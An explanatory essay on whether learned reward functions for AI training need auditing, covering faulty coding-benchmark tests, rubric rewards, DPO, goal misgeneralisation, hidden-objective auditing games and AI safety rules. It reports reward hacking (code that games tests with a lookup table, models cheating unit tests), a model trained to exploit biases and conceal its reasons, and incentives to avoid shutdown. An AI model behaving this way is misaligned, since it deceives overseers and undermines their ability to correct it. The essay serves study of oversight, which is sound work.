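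Someone outside the system also needs to check which possible rewards it considers, because it can't query people about one that was left out. Random samples help only if they include cases where the omission matters. The outside reviewer would also have to examine the system's assumptions about human error, which determine how much weight it gives to a correction.

Finally, the off switch has to work even when the system's calculations are wrong. Carey shows that a robot programmed to obey every shutdown order can still have a reason to avoid situations where it might receive one. He recommends a shutdown module small and simple enough for people to verify, together with a system that has no incentive to remove or bypass it under a wide range of possible errors. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one. The module would limit the damage from a bad reward function without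 anyone auditing that function, provided someone noticed the bad behaviour in time to shut the system down.

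## Could checking something else replace checking the reward?

An off switch limits the damage from a bad reward function, but training still uses that function. Developers can also try to avoid having a learned reward function that needs an audit, either by setting the reward with a program or a written rubric or by training a policy directly on people's comparisons. Or they can examine the finished system instead of the reward function.

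### Programs that check the answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model receives a reward when a program accepts its answer. The program might compare a number with the known solution, run code against unit tests, or check a formal proof. This reward function is written rather than learned from people, and it can contain bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated flawed answers and compared how lax and strict checkers treated them. An existing open-source maths checker accepted some answers that were incomplete by Ray's stricter standard.

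The best-known audits of such programs concern coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. Each comes with unit tests, which run the changed code and compare its results with the expected ones. These tests evaluate finished models, but developers use the same kind of test as a reward.

Three engineers had already reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates from which the 500 problems were chosen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review of 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

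| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests need a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentions |
| Tests demand features that the description omits | 18.8% | The description covers one bug in a function, and the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

The rate of faulty problems is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing. But these faulty problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark.

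OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, but withdrew that advice less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of cases are unsolvable. Yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, and in other cases the models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

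### What faulty tests do to training

A test that rejects every correct fix mostly wastes a training task, but one that accepts a wrong fix is more dangerous because training then makes that fix more likely. Engineers in the SWE-bench Pro audit judged low test coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for this fault in data that developers had used for training. The developers had kept these records of a coding agent's work because the fix in each one passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes and compared their behaviour with that of the known correct fixes. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently in a situation the problem description covered. Many of the differences were harmless, but a language model judged 6.9% of the fixes to be wrong. In a second public training set, the figure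 was 5.4%. One wrong fix recognised the random numbers the test used and returned answers from a table. No person checked these judgements, and three separate model reviews of the first set gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%.

How much this matters depends on the type of error. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict at random 15% of the time. A correct program then earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so training still favours the correct program. But if a gap in the tests lets one wrong program pass every time, that program always earns 1, the same as a correct one. If the model finds the wrong program more easily than a correct one, training will reinforce it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites one experiment in which systematic errors of this kind stalled or ruined training, and another in which making half the checkers too lenient lowered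 true capability by 7 points.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 tasks, rewarding one group with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 extra tests per task. On new problems, the main model did only 0.2 percentage points better when trained with the extra tests. Yet the original tests had accepted 2,821 programs that the extra tests rejected, and about half of the reward for these went to code that was really wrong. The models didn't produce more such programs as training went on, and they had been making the same mistakes before it began. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the harm could still be greater with larger models or longer training.

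Zhang also showed that an audit before training can identify tasks where wrong code is likely to be rewarded. The audit sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The tasks with the highest counts were largely those where training later rewarded the most wrong code, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Programmed checks still need an audit, and whether the audit finds flaws depends on the auditor. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 try to cheat the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems, it succeeded on 22.4% of them. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8%. Repairs need checking too. When a language model wrote tests to close the gaps in the originals, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct fix.

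These audits have an advantage over audits of reward models because auditors can settle many disputes by running code. An auditor can run a new test on the correct fix and the wrong one, and keep the test only if the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails. Rajan used this method to get working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Auditors can't do the same for a reward model that scores essays, because there is no correct essay to compare with a bad one.

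Proof checkers come closest to making an audit of the reward unnecessary. A sound proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of a formal logic. However, someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. If a mistranslated theorem is about whole numbers that are both even and odd, any conclusion about them has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist. People also rarely ask language models to prove theorems.

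### Rubrics that people can read

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a good response. A language model judges which criteria the response meets, and the reward is usually those criteria's share of the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, which used one fixed set of principles to guide training on all tasks. Newer methods use a separate rubric for each prompt.

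Rubrics are an improvement over a network that outputs an unexplained number, because anyone can read them. But people may not read them, since a training set with 10,000 prompts and ten criteria for each contains 100,000 criteria, and developers often have language models write them.

Even sensible criteria can add up to a bad reward. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for stating a key fact, 2 for advising the user to see a doctor, and 1 for brevity. A short answer that gives only the advice scores 3/8. A rambling answer that includes the advice and the fact scores 7/8, even if it contains several false statements, because no criterion penalises them.

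*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which this happened. Criteria that reward the presence of some content carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Training made answers more complete but also longer, less accurate and worse overall. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. An auditor who read each criterion separately could have approved all of them and missed the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tests rubrics against adversarial answers and repairs them before training begins, which is again an audit of the reward.

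The judge can also misapply a good rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score for empty assurances or generic safety advice when the required content is missing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. The policy exploits the judge if the average bias grows during training.

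*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from a different model family. A widening gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the training judge's errors, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge gives higher scores. But if both judges overrate confident answers, both scores can rise as the policy grows more confident, without the gap widening.

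A developer who uses rubrics therefore has to check the criteria, how they are combined, and how the judge interprets them. Checking the judge means checking a learned reward function, because a language model's judgement is also learned from data. This check is easier than usual, though, because the questions are narrower. People will disagree less about whether an answer mentions a particular drug interaction than about whether it's a good answer.

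### A reward without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. There is still a reward function, but it is implicit in the policy. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ideal policy under a drift penalty of strength β gives

reward = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant for each prompt

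DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Training then adjusts the policy until the implied rewards fit people's choices.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training quadruples the probability of answer A and halves that of answer B. Without the constant, A's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14 and B's is 0.1 × log ½ = −0.07. With this gap of 0.21, the policy implies a 55% chance that people prefer A.

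An auditor with access to both the trained model and the reference model can calculate DPO's implicit reward for any response, so tests for length bias or invented details work much as they do on an ordinary reward model. These tests are still needed because the implicit reward is learned from the same comparisons an ordinary reward model would use. In the experiments by Hahm and colleagues, DPO spread the planted keyword to every response, just as reinforcement learning did.

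DPO also removes the best time for an audit. It fits the reward and trains the policy in the same step, so nobody can inspect the finished reward before a policy has learned from it. Developers can check only the comparisons beforehand.

The implicit reward can also miss faults in the trained system, because it measures only what training changed. If the starting model flatters users in half its responses and the trained model still does, the probability ratio for flattery is about 1, so the implicit reward shows no preference for it.

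### A correct reward and the wrong goal

All of these substitutes concern the reward. But even a perfect reward function doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues it, because training selects policies only by the reward they earn on the training tasks. If two different goals lead to the same behaviour on those tasks, training may produce a policy that pursues either one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the policy pursues the wrong one.

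Suppose the goal in the grid world studied by Michaud and colleagues were always in the top left corner during training. The reward function correctly gives 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy that looks for the goal earns 1 in every training episode, and so does a policy that always walks to the top left. If the goal later appears in the bottom right, the second policy will walk to an empty corner and earn 0. An audit of the reward function would find nothing wrong, since 0 is the correct reward for this failure.

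Policy training has the same ambiguity as reward learning, which comes before it. Just as human choices may not be enough to identify the right reward function, rewards may not be enough to identify the goal the policy has learned. More varied training tasks help with both problems.

A policy can also keep an unwanted ability when its reward is correct. Zhang cites an experiment in which a model trained on a correct reward cheated only 3% of the time but kept the ability to cheat. These cases are the main argument for auditing the system itself, because errors in the comparisons, the reward function or the training affect users only through the finished system.

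### The auditing game

In 2025, researchers tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal in a finished system. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes how one team secretly prepared a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model:

1. They invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents that described these biases as real.
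2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It put chocolate in recipes where chocolate made no sense.
3. They tested it on the other five, and it exploited those too.
4. They also trained it never to admit why it did these things.

The third step matters for the choice between auditing rewards and auditing systems. Training had never rewarded the model for exploiting those five biases, so a list of the behaviours that earned rewards would have left them out. The model had learned more generally to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

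Four other teams then had to explain the model's odd behaviour and list its biases. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data. One successful team needed just 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It found the documents about reward-model biases with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. But Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text about misbehaving AI systems worked equally well. The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a particular response. It picked out features related to reward-model biases while the model was writing a recipe with chocolate, and switching those features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

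Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model's faults may also have no small set of documents that explains them.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. They used DPO on pairs that contrasted a response exploiting many biases with one exploiting few, and the model again learned to exploit biases that the pairs didn't cover. So a hidden objective can arise even when there is no separate reward model to inspect.

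Questioning the replicated model was also less effective. In the original game, having the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a description of its own strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods failed almost completely after the model had been trained to resist questioning. One internal feature was active when the model exploited biases as different as recommending films and writing unnecessary decimal places. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and no team tested whether an auditor who didn't know the answer would have recognised it.

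In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and had a language model investigate each one. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat interface. The best additional tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal activity helped less, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

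The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the target had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but it helped much less when the target had learned from example conversations. Developers can't count on real faults being as easy to find as those learned from documents.

These rates also overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right, but in a real audit nobody would tell it which guess was correct. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one.

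Some failures may occur because the target models don't reliably show their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models and kept the seven that showed the planted behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model.

Auditing the system could in principle replace auditing the reward, because it covers faults from every source. But in experiments so far, it has missed many of the faults that researchers planted, even though the auditors knew there was something to find.

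### Inferring a reward from the system

Instead of searching for odd behaviour, an auditor can treat the trained model as the demonstrator and ask what reward function would explain its responses. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, do this for models trained to avoid toxic language:

1. They give the same prompt to the model before and after this training, and treat the later model's response as the preferred one.
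2. They convert each response into a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal values, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them.
3. They use the Bradley-Terry formula to find which weights fit the pairs, keeping a range of plausible weights instead of a single best set.
4. They repeat this with new pairs for five rounds, and the range narrows each time.
5. They train the original model on the inferred reward and compare the result with training on the true one.

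The true reward was a separate classifier's toxicity score, so the researchers could check the inferred rewards against it. Rewards from the second round onwards reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first round's reward led to reward hacking, with repetitive text that broke off abruptly. This is evidence that an inferred reward can look plausible before there is enough data to make it safe to train on.

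The auditor can also use the range of weights to judge when to distrust the inferred reward. In one test, the uncertainty about a response's reward correlated at 0.989 with how unusual the response was, but a weighted sum tends to produce this result automatically. If a weight is uncertain by 0.1, a feature value of 1 makes the reward uncertain by 0.1, while an extreme value of 10 makes it uncertain by 1. The method can therefore flag unusual text without any information about whether the inferred reward is wrong there. Narrowing has a similar weakness, because more data will usually narrow the range of weights even if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features.

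Bou and colleagues acknowledge that their reward formula is restrictive and that they tested only one goal on fairly small models. The largest had about a billion parameters and wrote responses of around 20 tokens. A more basic limit is that the method reconstructs a reward from behaviour, so it has the same ambiguities as every other method that does so. The inferred reward may not reflect behaviour that appears only in situations the prompts don't cover. It is also a learned reward function, so the auditor would have to audit it too before deciding whether to trust it.

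### Are reward functions still easier to understand?

Michaud and colleagues argued for examining the reward function even though the policy chooses the actions. They borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they'll reach the airport. The goal is much simpler than the route. Michaud and colleagues expected human goals to be too complicated to write down, but they also expected that complexity to grow slowly, if at all, while policies kept getting more complicated. Reward functions would then become easier to understand relative to policies.

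This reasoning applies better to a robot in a grid than to a language model. A reward model is usually a language model too, and it can be larger than the policy it trains. In the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained a 3-billion-parameter policy. The reward model's internal workings are unlikely to be easier to read than the policy's.

The airport example also leaves out how the passenger recognizes an airport. "Give correct medical advice" is a short goal, but a network that scores medical advice needs much of the knowledge required to give it. Developers could use a smaller reward model, but it would be less accurate. The smallest Skywork model, for example, was about 16 points less accurate on RewardBench 2 than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

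Judging is also likely to get harder. Zhang cites evidence that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect, along with a proof that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't reduce the need for correct human labels by more than half. If reward models have to improve along with policies, they will probably become more complicated too. An auditor would then have to examine a complicated network even if the goal itself stayed simple.

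But simplicity isn't the only reason to audit rewards. Michaud and colleagues also wanted to find a bad reward function before training anything on it, and auditors can check a large reward model before using it for training just as they can a small one. A reward model is also easy to test, because it gives one number for any response an auditor writes, with no explanations that might mislead. The model in the auditing game was trained specifically to give misleading explanations.

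The difference between auditing a policy and auditing a reward model is greatest for rare failures. If a policy gives a dangerous kind of answer once in 100,000 responses, an auditor needs hundreds of thousands of samples to be fairly sure of seeing it. The auditor can quickly calculate the policy's probability of giving one particular wording, but there may be millions of wordings. With a reward model, the auditor can write a few such answers and compare their scores with those of safe ones. If the dangerous answers score higher, the developer can find out before further training that it is likely to make them more common. The auditor still has to think of the dangerous answer, and a good score for the safe answer doesn't show what the policy will learn from it.

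## What would a credible alternative to auditing have to show?

A developer who wants to stop auditing reward functions has to give other people another reason to trust those functions, and learning the rewards well isn't enough by itself. Leike and colleagues are among the most hopeful writers on reward learning, but they ask how anyone could be confident that their own research programme had succeeded, even if it had. They think this would take additional techniques, and they discuss five.

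| Source of trust | How it works | Does someone still examine each learned reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Design choices | Learn the reward separately from the policy, or have the system write a plan that a person can approve | Yes, but the job is easier |
| Testing | Score the reward function on held-out feedback, or have an attacker look for failures | Yes |
| Interpretability | Work out what the network responds to | Yes |
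| Formal verification | Prove that the trained network meets a specification | Yes, with a proof instead of a sample |
| Theoretical guarantees | Prove in advance that the learning algorithm will give accurate results with enough data | Not if the proof's assumptions hold |

Only a guarantee about the learning algorithm could remove the need to inspect each reward function it produces. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described a "dire lack" of such guarantees for popular neural networks. Later proofs, such as Zhu and colleagues' proof for pessimistic learners, apply to much simpler reward functions than those developers use for language models.

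Formal verification needs a precise statement of what the network must do. It is easy to write one for a rule like "never recommend more than four grams a day", but hard for a goal like "give good medical advice". Leike and colleagues suggest that another model could learn the specification, but they concede that a proof would then be only as useful as the learned specification is accurate. Someone would therefore have to audit the specification instead of the reward.

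They also propose safety certificates, meaning evidence that would convince a third party to trust a system. A certificate could be a score on a secret test that an outside body holds, evidence about the network's inner workings, or a proof that a computer can check. A certificate lets a customer or regulator rely on someone else's examination of the system, so it doesn't remove the need for one.

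### A driving test for values

The examination could be very short. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for a kind of driving test, a few questions that a person could put to any robot to find out whether its behaviour fits her values. They call a robot's policy ε-aligned if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

A robot is aligned to within ε if its regret is at most ε from every starting state s. Regret is V*(s) − V^π(s), where V*(s) is the best expected return from s under the person's reward function and V^π(s) is the expected return of the robot's policy π under the same function. Alignment is exact when ε is 0. The goal is to find the smallest test that misaligned robots rarely pass and aligned robots rarely fail.

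Two questions can settle a thousand decisions, as an invented example shows. A self-driving car loses *a* points for each minute of travel and *b* points for each dollar of toll. Asked about two tolls, its owner says they would pay $2 to save ten minutes, but not $8.

- If the car would also pay $2, then 10a > 2b.
- If the car would also refuse to pay $8, then 8b > 10a.

These two answers put b/a between 1.25 and 5. If every toll road in the area charges less than $2 or more than $8 to save ten minutes, the car will make the owner's choice at all of them, and the tester can skip the other questions.

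Brown and colleagues prove that efficient exact tests of this sort exist if the robot is rational and its reward function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows about. A rational robot always picks the best action under its own reward function. The tester can ask for the weights, the reward in particular states, the long-term value of states and actions, or preferences between sequences of events. A single test works for every such robot, and nobody has to compute each robot's best policy.

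Brown and colleagues require every policy that is best under the robot's reward function to be best under the person's as well. A test that checked only whether the person's best policy is also best under the robot's reward function would be too weak, because a reward of 0 for everything would pass it. Every policy is equally good under that reward, so the robot could do anything.

A robot that passes a test in one environment may fail in another. Suppose the owner's ratio b/a is 2 and the car's is 3. Both would pay $2 to save ten minutes, and both would refuse to pay $8. But if a new road saves ten minutes for $4, the owner would take it and the car would not. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can design the test environments, watching the robot's policy in two of them can verify alignment across infinitely many others. A tester who could set the tolls would offer the car a road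 that saves ten minutes for $4.99, and then one that saves ten minutes for $5.01. If the car accepts the first and refuses the second, its ratio is within about 0.2% of the owner's, so the two would make the same choice on nearly every possible toll road.

The conditions are hard to meet outside such examples. If the car's reward function also gave points for passing a certain billboard, neither question about tolls would reveal it, so the test can miss the kind of spurious feature that audits look for. Rationality matters because a rational robot's answers match its behaviour. The language model in Anthropic's auditing game gave misleading answers because its developers had trained it to. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the tester can watch the robot but can't ask it questions.

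The tester also has to know her own reward function. When she can't write it down, Brown and colleagues suggest learning it from her choices and using the learned version to generate the test. Any mistake in the learned version would carry over into the test, so someone would have to check for it.

Even when everything works, people still examine each robot after it has learned, so this makes auditing easier but doesn't replace it. Still, if auditing became easy enough, most of the reason to want an alternative would disappear.

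### Asking the reward function for reasons

The billboard problem arises because the tester sees only the car's choices, not what they depend on. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) has the system explain its rewards as well. Its example is a self-driving car that learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog on its own, so they fit three different reward functions: one for stopping for people with dogs, one for people or dogs, and one for any object, including a plastic bag.

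In a simplified version, one reward function gives 10 points for stopping for a person and none for stopping for a dog, while another gives 5 points for each. Both give 10 points whenever a person and a dog appear together, so they score every recording alike. Asking where the 10 points come from separates them at once. The method has four steps:

1. The tester picks a situation from the recordings.
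2. The system reports the reward there and how much each feature influenced it.
3. If the explanation looks wrong, the tester supplies the right one or the system offers an explanation from another reward function that fits the data. In the second case, the tester says which explanation is closer to the truth.
4. The system rules out reward functions whose explanations conflict with the tester's answers, then repeats the process until one passes every test.

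The advantage is that a tester can catch the failure with a lone dog without ever having thought of a lone dog. Mahmud and colleagues contrast this with the test by Brown and colleagues, which they say can detect a bad reward function but can't repair it or check unfamiliar situations. (That last criticism is too strong for a tester who can design the environments, if the other assumptions hold.)

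The tester needs to know what makes a situation good or bad, and the explanation has to use features she recognises, such as "dog". There is no clear list of such features for a reward model that scores essays, and the features it responds to may have no names. If the recordings contained no dogs, explaining the rewards in them would not warn the tester about dogs. The method is also an audit, followed by a repair step.

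### Certifying the method instead of the reward

Car makers crash-test only a few cars of each model and then control the production line. The equivalent for reward learning would be to try a method on many tasks, audit every reward function it produces, and stop auditing once the record is good enough.

The length of that record determines how low a failure rate it can support. If a method produces a seriously wrong reward function on a share p of tasks, the chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)^N. With p at 1% and N at 300, the chance is 4.9%, so 300 reward functions without a serious error support a failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, when there are no failures in N tasks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/N.

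| Reward functions audited | Serious errors found | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Below 26% |
| 300 | 0 | Below 1% |
| 300 | 1 | Below 1.6% |
| 30,000 | 0 | Below 0.01% |

A short record of success can be badly misleading. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games comparing rewards learned from people's preferences with the games' true rewards. The learned reward followed the true one closely in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, but poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Anyone who had tested the method only on the first three games would have thought it reliable.

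The figures in the table also assume that the trials are independent. If a developer trains 30 reward functions on each of ten data sets, and serious errors come from the data, the result is closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and the limit is 26% rather than 1%.

The trial tasks must also resemble the tasks in use. If one task in ten is unlike anything in the trials, the method could fail on all of those and on 1% of the rest, for an overall failure rate of about 11%. Auditors must also be able to recognise serious errors. In *AuditBench*, an investigator using the most successful tool found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs. If auditors caught 58% of serious errors, 300 clean results would support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate. But if auditors could never recognise some kind of error, no number of trials would show how often it occurs.

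These conditions conflict. Auditors recognise errors most reliably on small artificial tasks where they know the true reward, but these tasks are the least like real use. Trials on real tasks are slow to collect. A company that trained ten reward functions a year would need 30 years to reach 300, and it would have changed its method many times by then. A new base model, a new group of raters or stronger optimisation can make the old record a poor guide. For example, Malik and colleagues found that reward models with excellent benchmark scores often failed when the policy came from a different base model.

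How low the failure rate needs to be depends on what a failure would cost. Leaving aside other benefits, auditing one more reward function is worthwhile if

failure rate × chance that the audit catches the failure × damage > cost of the audit

Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and catches 60% of serious errors. For a music recommender with a failure rate of 1% and possible damage of $100,000, the audit saves $600 on average, so it isn't worth doing. For an agent that could do $1 billion of damage, the audit saves $60,000 on average even if the failure rate is only 0.01%. The agent therefore needs the audit even though its learning method is a hundred times more reliable. Skipping the audit would make sense only if the agent's failure rate were below about 1 in 30,000, and showing that would take around 90,000 trials without a failure.

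The dollar amounts are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If better reward learning makes audits unnecessary, it will do so for some uses long before others.

### A standard that a proposal could fail

Other industries already have a form for arguments like this. A safety case, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it, is an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer could make a similar case for not auditing a learned reward function. Given the ways in which learned rewards go wrong, it would have to meet these requirements:

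- **Assumptions that someone can check.** "Our raters can tell true answers from false ones" is checkable, because a tester can give the raters answers whose truth is already known. "Our raters' choices reflect what they really value" isn't checkable until the developer says what would count against it.
- **A limit on regret under optimisation.** The limit has to apply to the policy that the developer will train, at the strength of optimisation that the developer will use. A small average error on a fixed set of comparisons doesn't provide one.
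- **Detection when conditions change.** The argument covers certain users, tools and tasks. Something has to notice when the system leaves that range, and the response has to take effect before serious harm does.
- **Evidence that outsiders can verify.** They need access to the models and data, or a secret test that the developer can't train for.

A strong result in one part of the case for replacing audits can't make up for a gap in another. A tight bound on regret, for example, guarantees nothing if it depends on a false assumption about the raters.

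This standard is fair even though audits don't meet it, because an audit is useful if it finds faults often enough to justify the effort, while an argument for not auditing has to be good enough to rely on. Meeting the standard would take a lot of checking, probably more than auditing one reward function, so it would save work only if the same argument covered many reward functions.

Leike and colleagues observe that choosing music gives an agent fewer chances to do damage than cleaning a room, and that different systems need different degrees of trust. A music recommender might be able to meet the standard with ordinary methods. Its developer assumes that listeners' choices between songs reflect what they enjoy, and can check this by surveying a random sample of them a week later. Outside researchers can run the same survey. Regret is limited because the worst playlist is merely unpleasant.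 If a small group of listeners stays on the old system, comparing the two groups will reveal a decline in the new one, and the developer can switch back. An audit of the reward function might still find something odd, such as a preference for songs with long titles, but it would matter little.

The survey matters because if the developer checked only whether people kept listening, and the reward function also came from how long they listened, the check would share the reward's bias, as OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o did. The case would also fail if the company used the same system to recommend dieting videos to teenagers, because the worst outcome would be much more harmful.

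Now suppose an agent manages a company's servers, using a reward function learned from engineers' comparisons of its work. It can delete data, spend money and change who has access to what. The developer would have to assume that engineers can tell a safe sequence of changes from a dangerous one, which gets harder as the sequences get longer. A single action could destroy the company's records, and an alarm raised after the deletion would be too late to prevent the loss. The proofs discussed earlier offer no useful limit on regret here, because they need either simple rewards and environments or good data about the actions that matter, and no one would want to destroy records to collect that data.

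The developer could improve this case more by restricting the agent than by improving its reward function. Backups that the agent cannot delete would turn a disaster into an inconvenience, even if the reward function were badly wrong. But such restrictions work only for dangers that someone has foreseen, and people will foresee fewer of them as the agent is allowed to do more.

### What laws and safety cases ask for

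None of the main legal or industry demands is an alternative to auditing rewards in this sense, and most of them don't address the reward directly. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep up-to-date records of each model's training, testing and evaluation results. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, and these duties apply from 2 August 2025. Such records could help an official question a developer's assumptions, but a provider can accurately document a flawed training process.

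Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, but that its law goes further by requiring them to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit duty applies from 2028 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

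These are good rules for letting outsiders verify evidence. However, the auditor verifies whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for managing catastrophic risk, which include publishing a safety framework and complying with it. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, through specified kinds of incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The requirements don't mention reward functions, so a developer could pass the audit even if its reward model favoured invented quotations.

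OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, comes closer to addressing the reward. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

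Several of the guidelines concern the behaviour that training rewards. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, developers should avoid reinforcing reward hacks, adjust their graders to penalise them, and have AI agents and people check the training data. The graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade people who monitor it. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models. This is sensible because a faulty grader can pass its errors on to every model it grades.

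Under the proposal, a training run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. But the proposal provides no bound on regret, and its main reviewers are the company's own senior managers, each with a veto. It covers reinforcement learning but not deployment. In effect, OpenAI is asking for more auditing of rewards, along with containment and monitoring in case the auditing fails. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, judged that the plan would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, though perhaps not enough.

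By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. On 16 November, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, which thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims, the first of which is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards. They will have access to selected models, training data and records of changes made during training, and will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask them to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of the employee-level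 access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Apollo's work on incentives is the closest any of these schemes comes to an outside audit of what a frontier developer rewards, but its scope is much narrower than whether the rewards reflect what people want. For example, training that rewarded flattery could pass, because a model can flatter users without subverting any safeguard.
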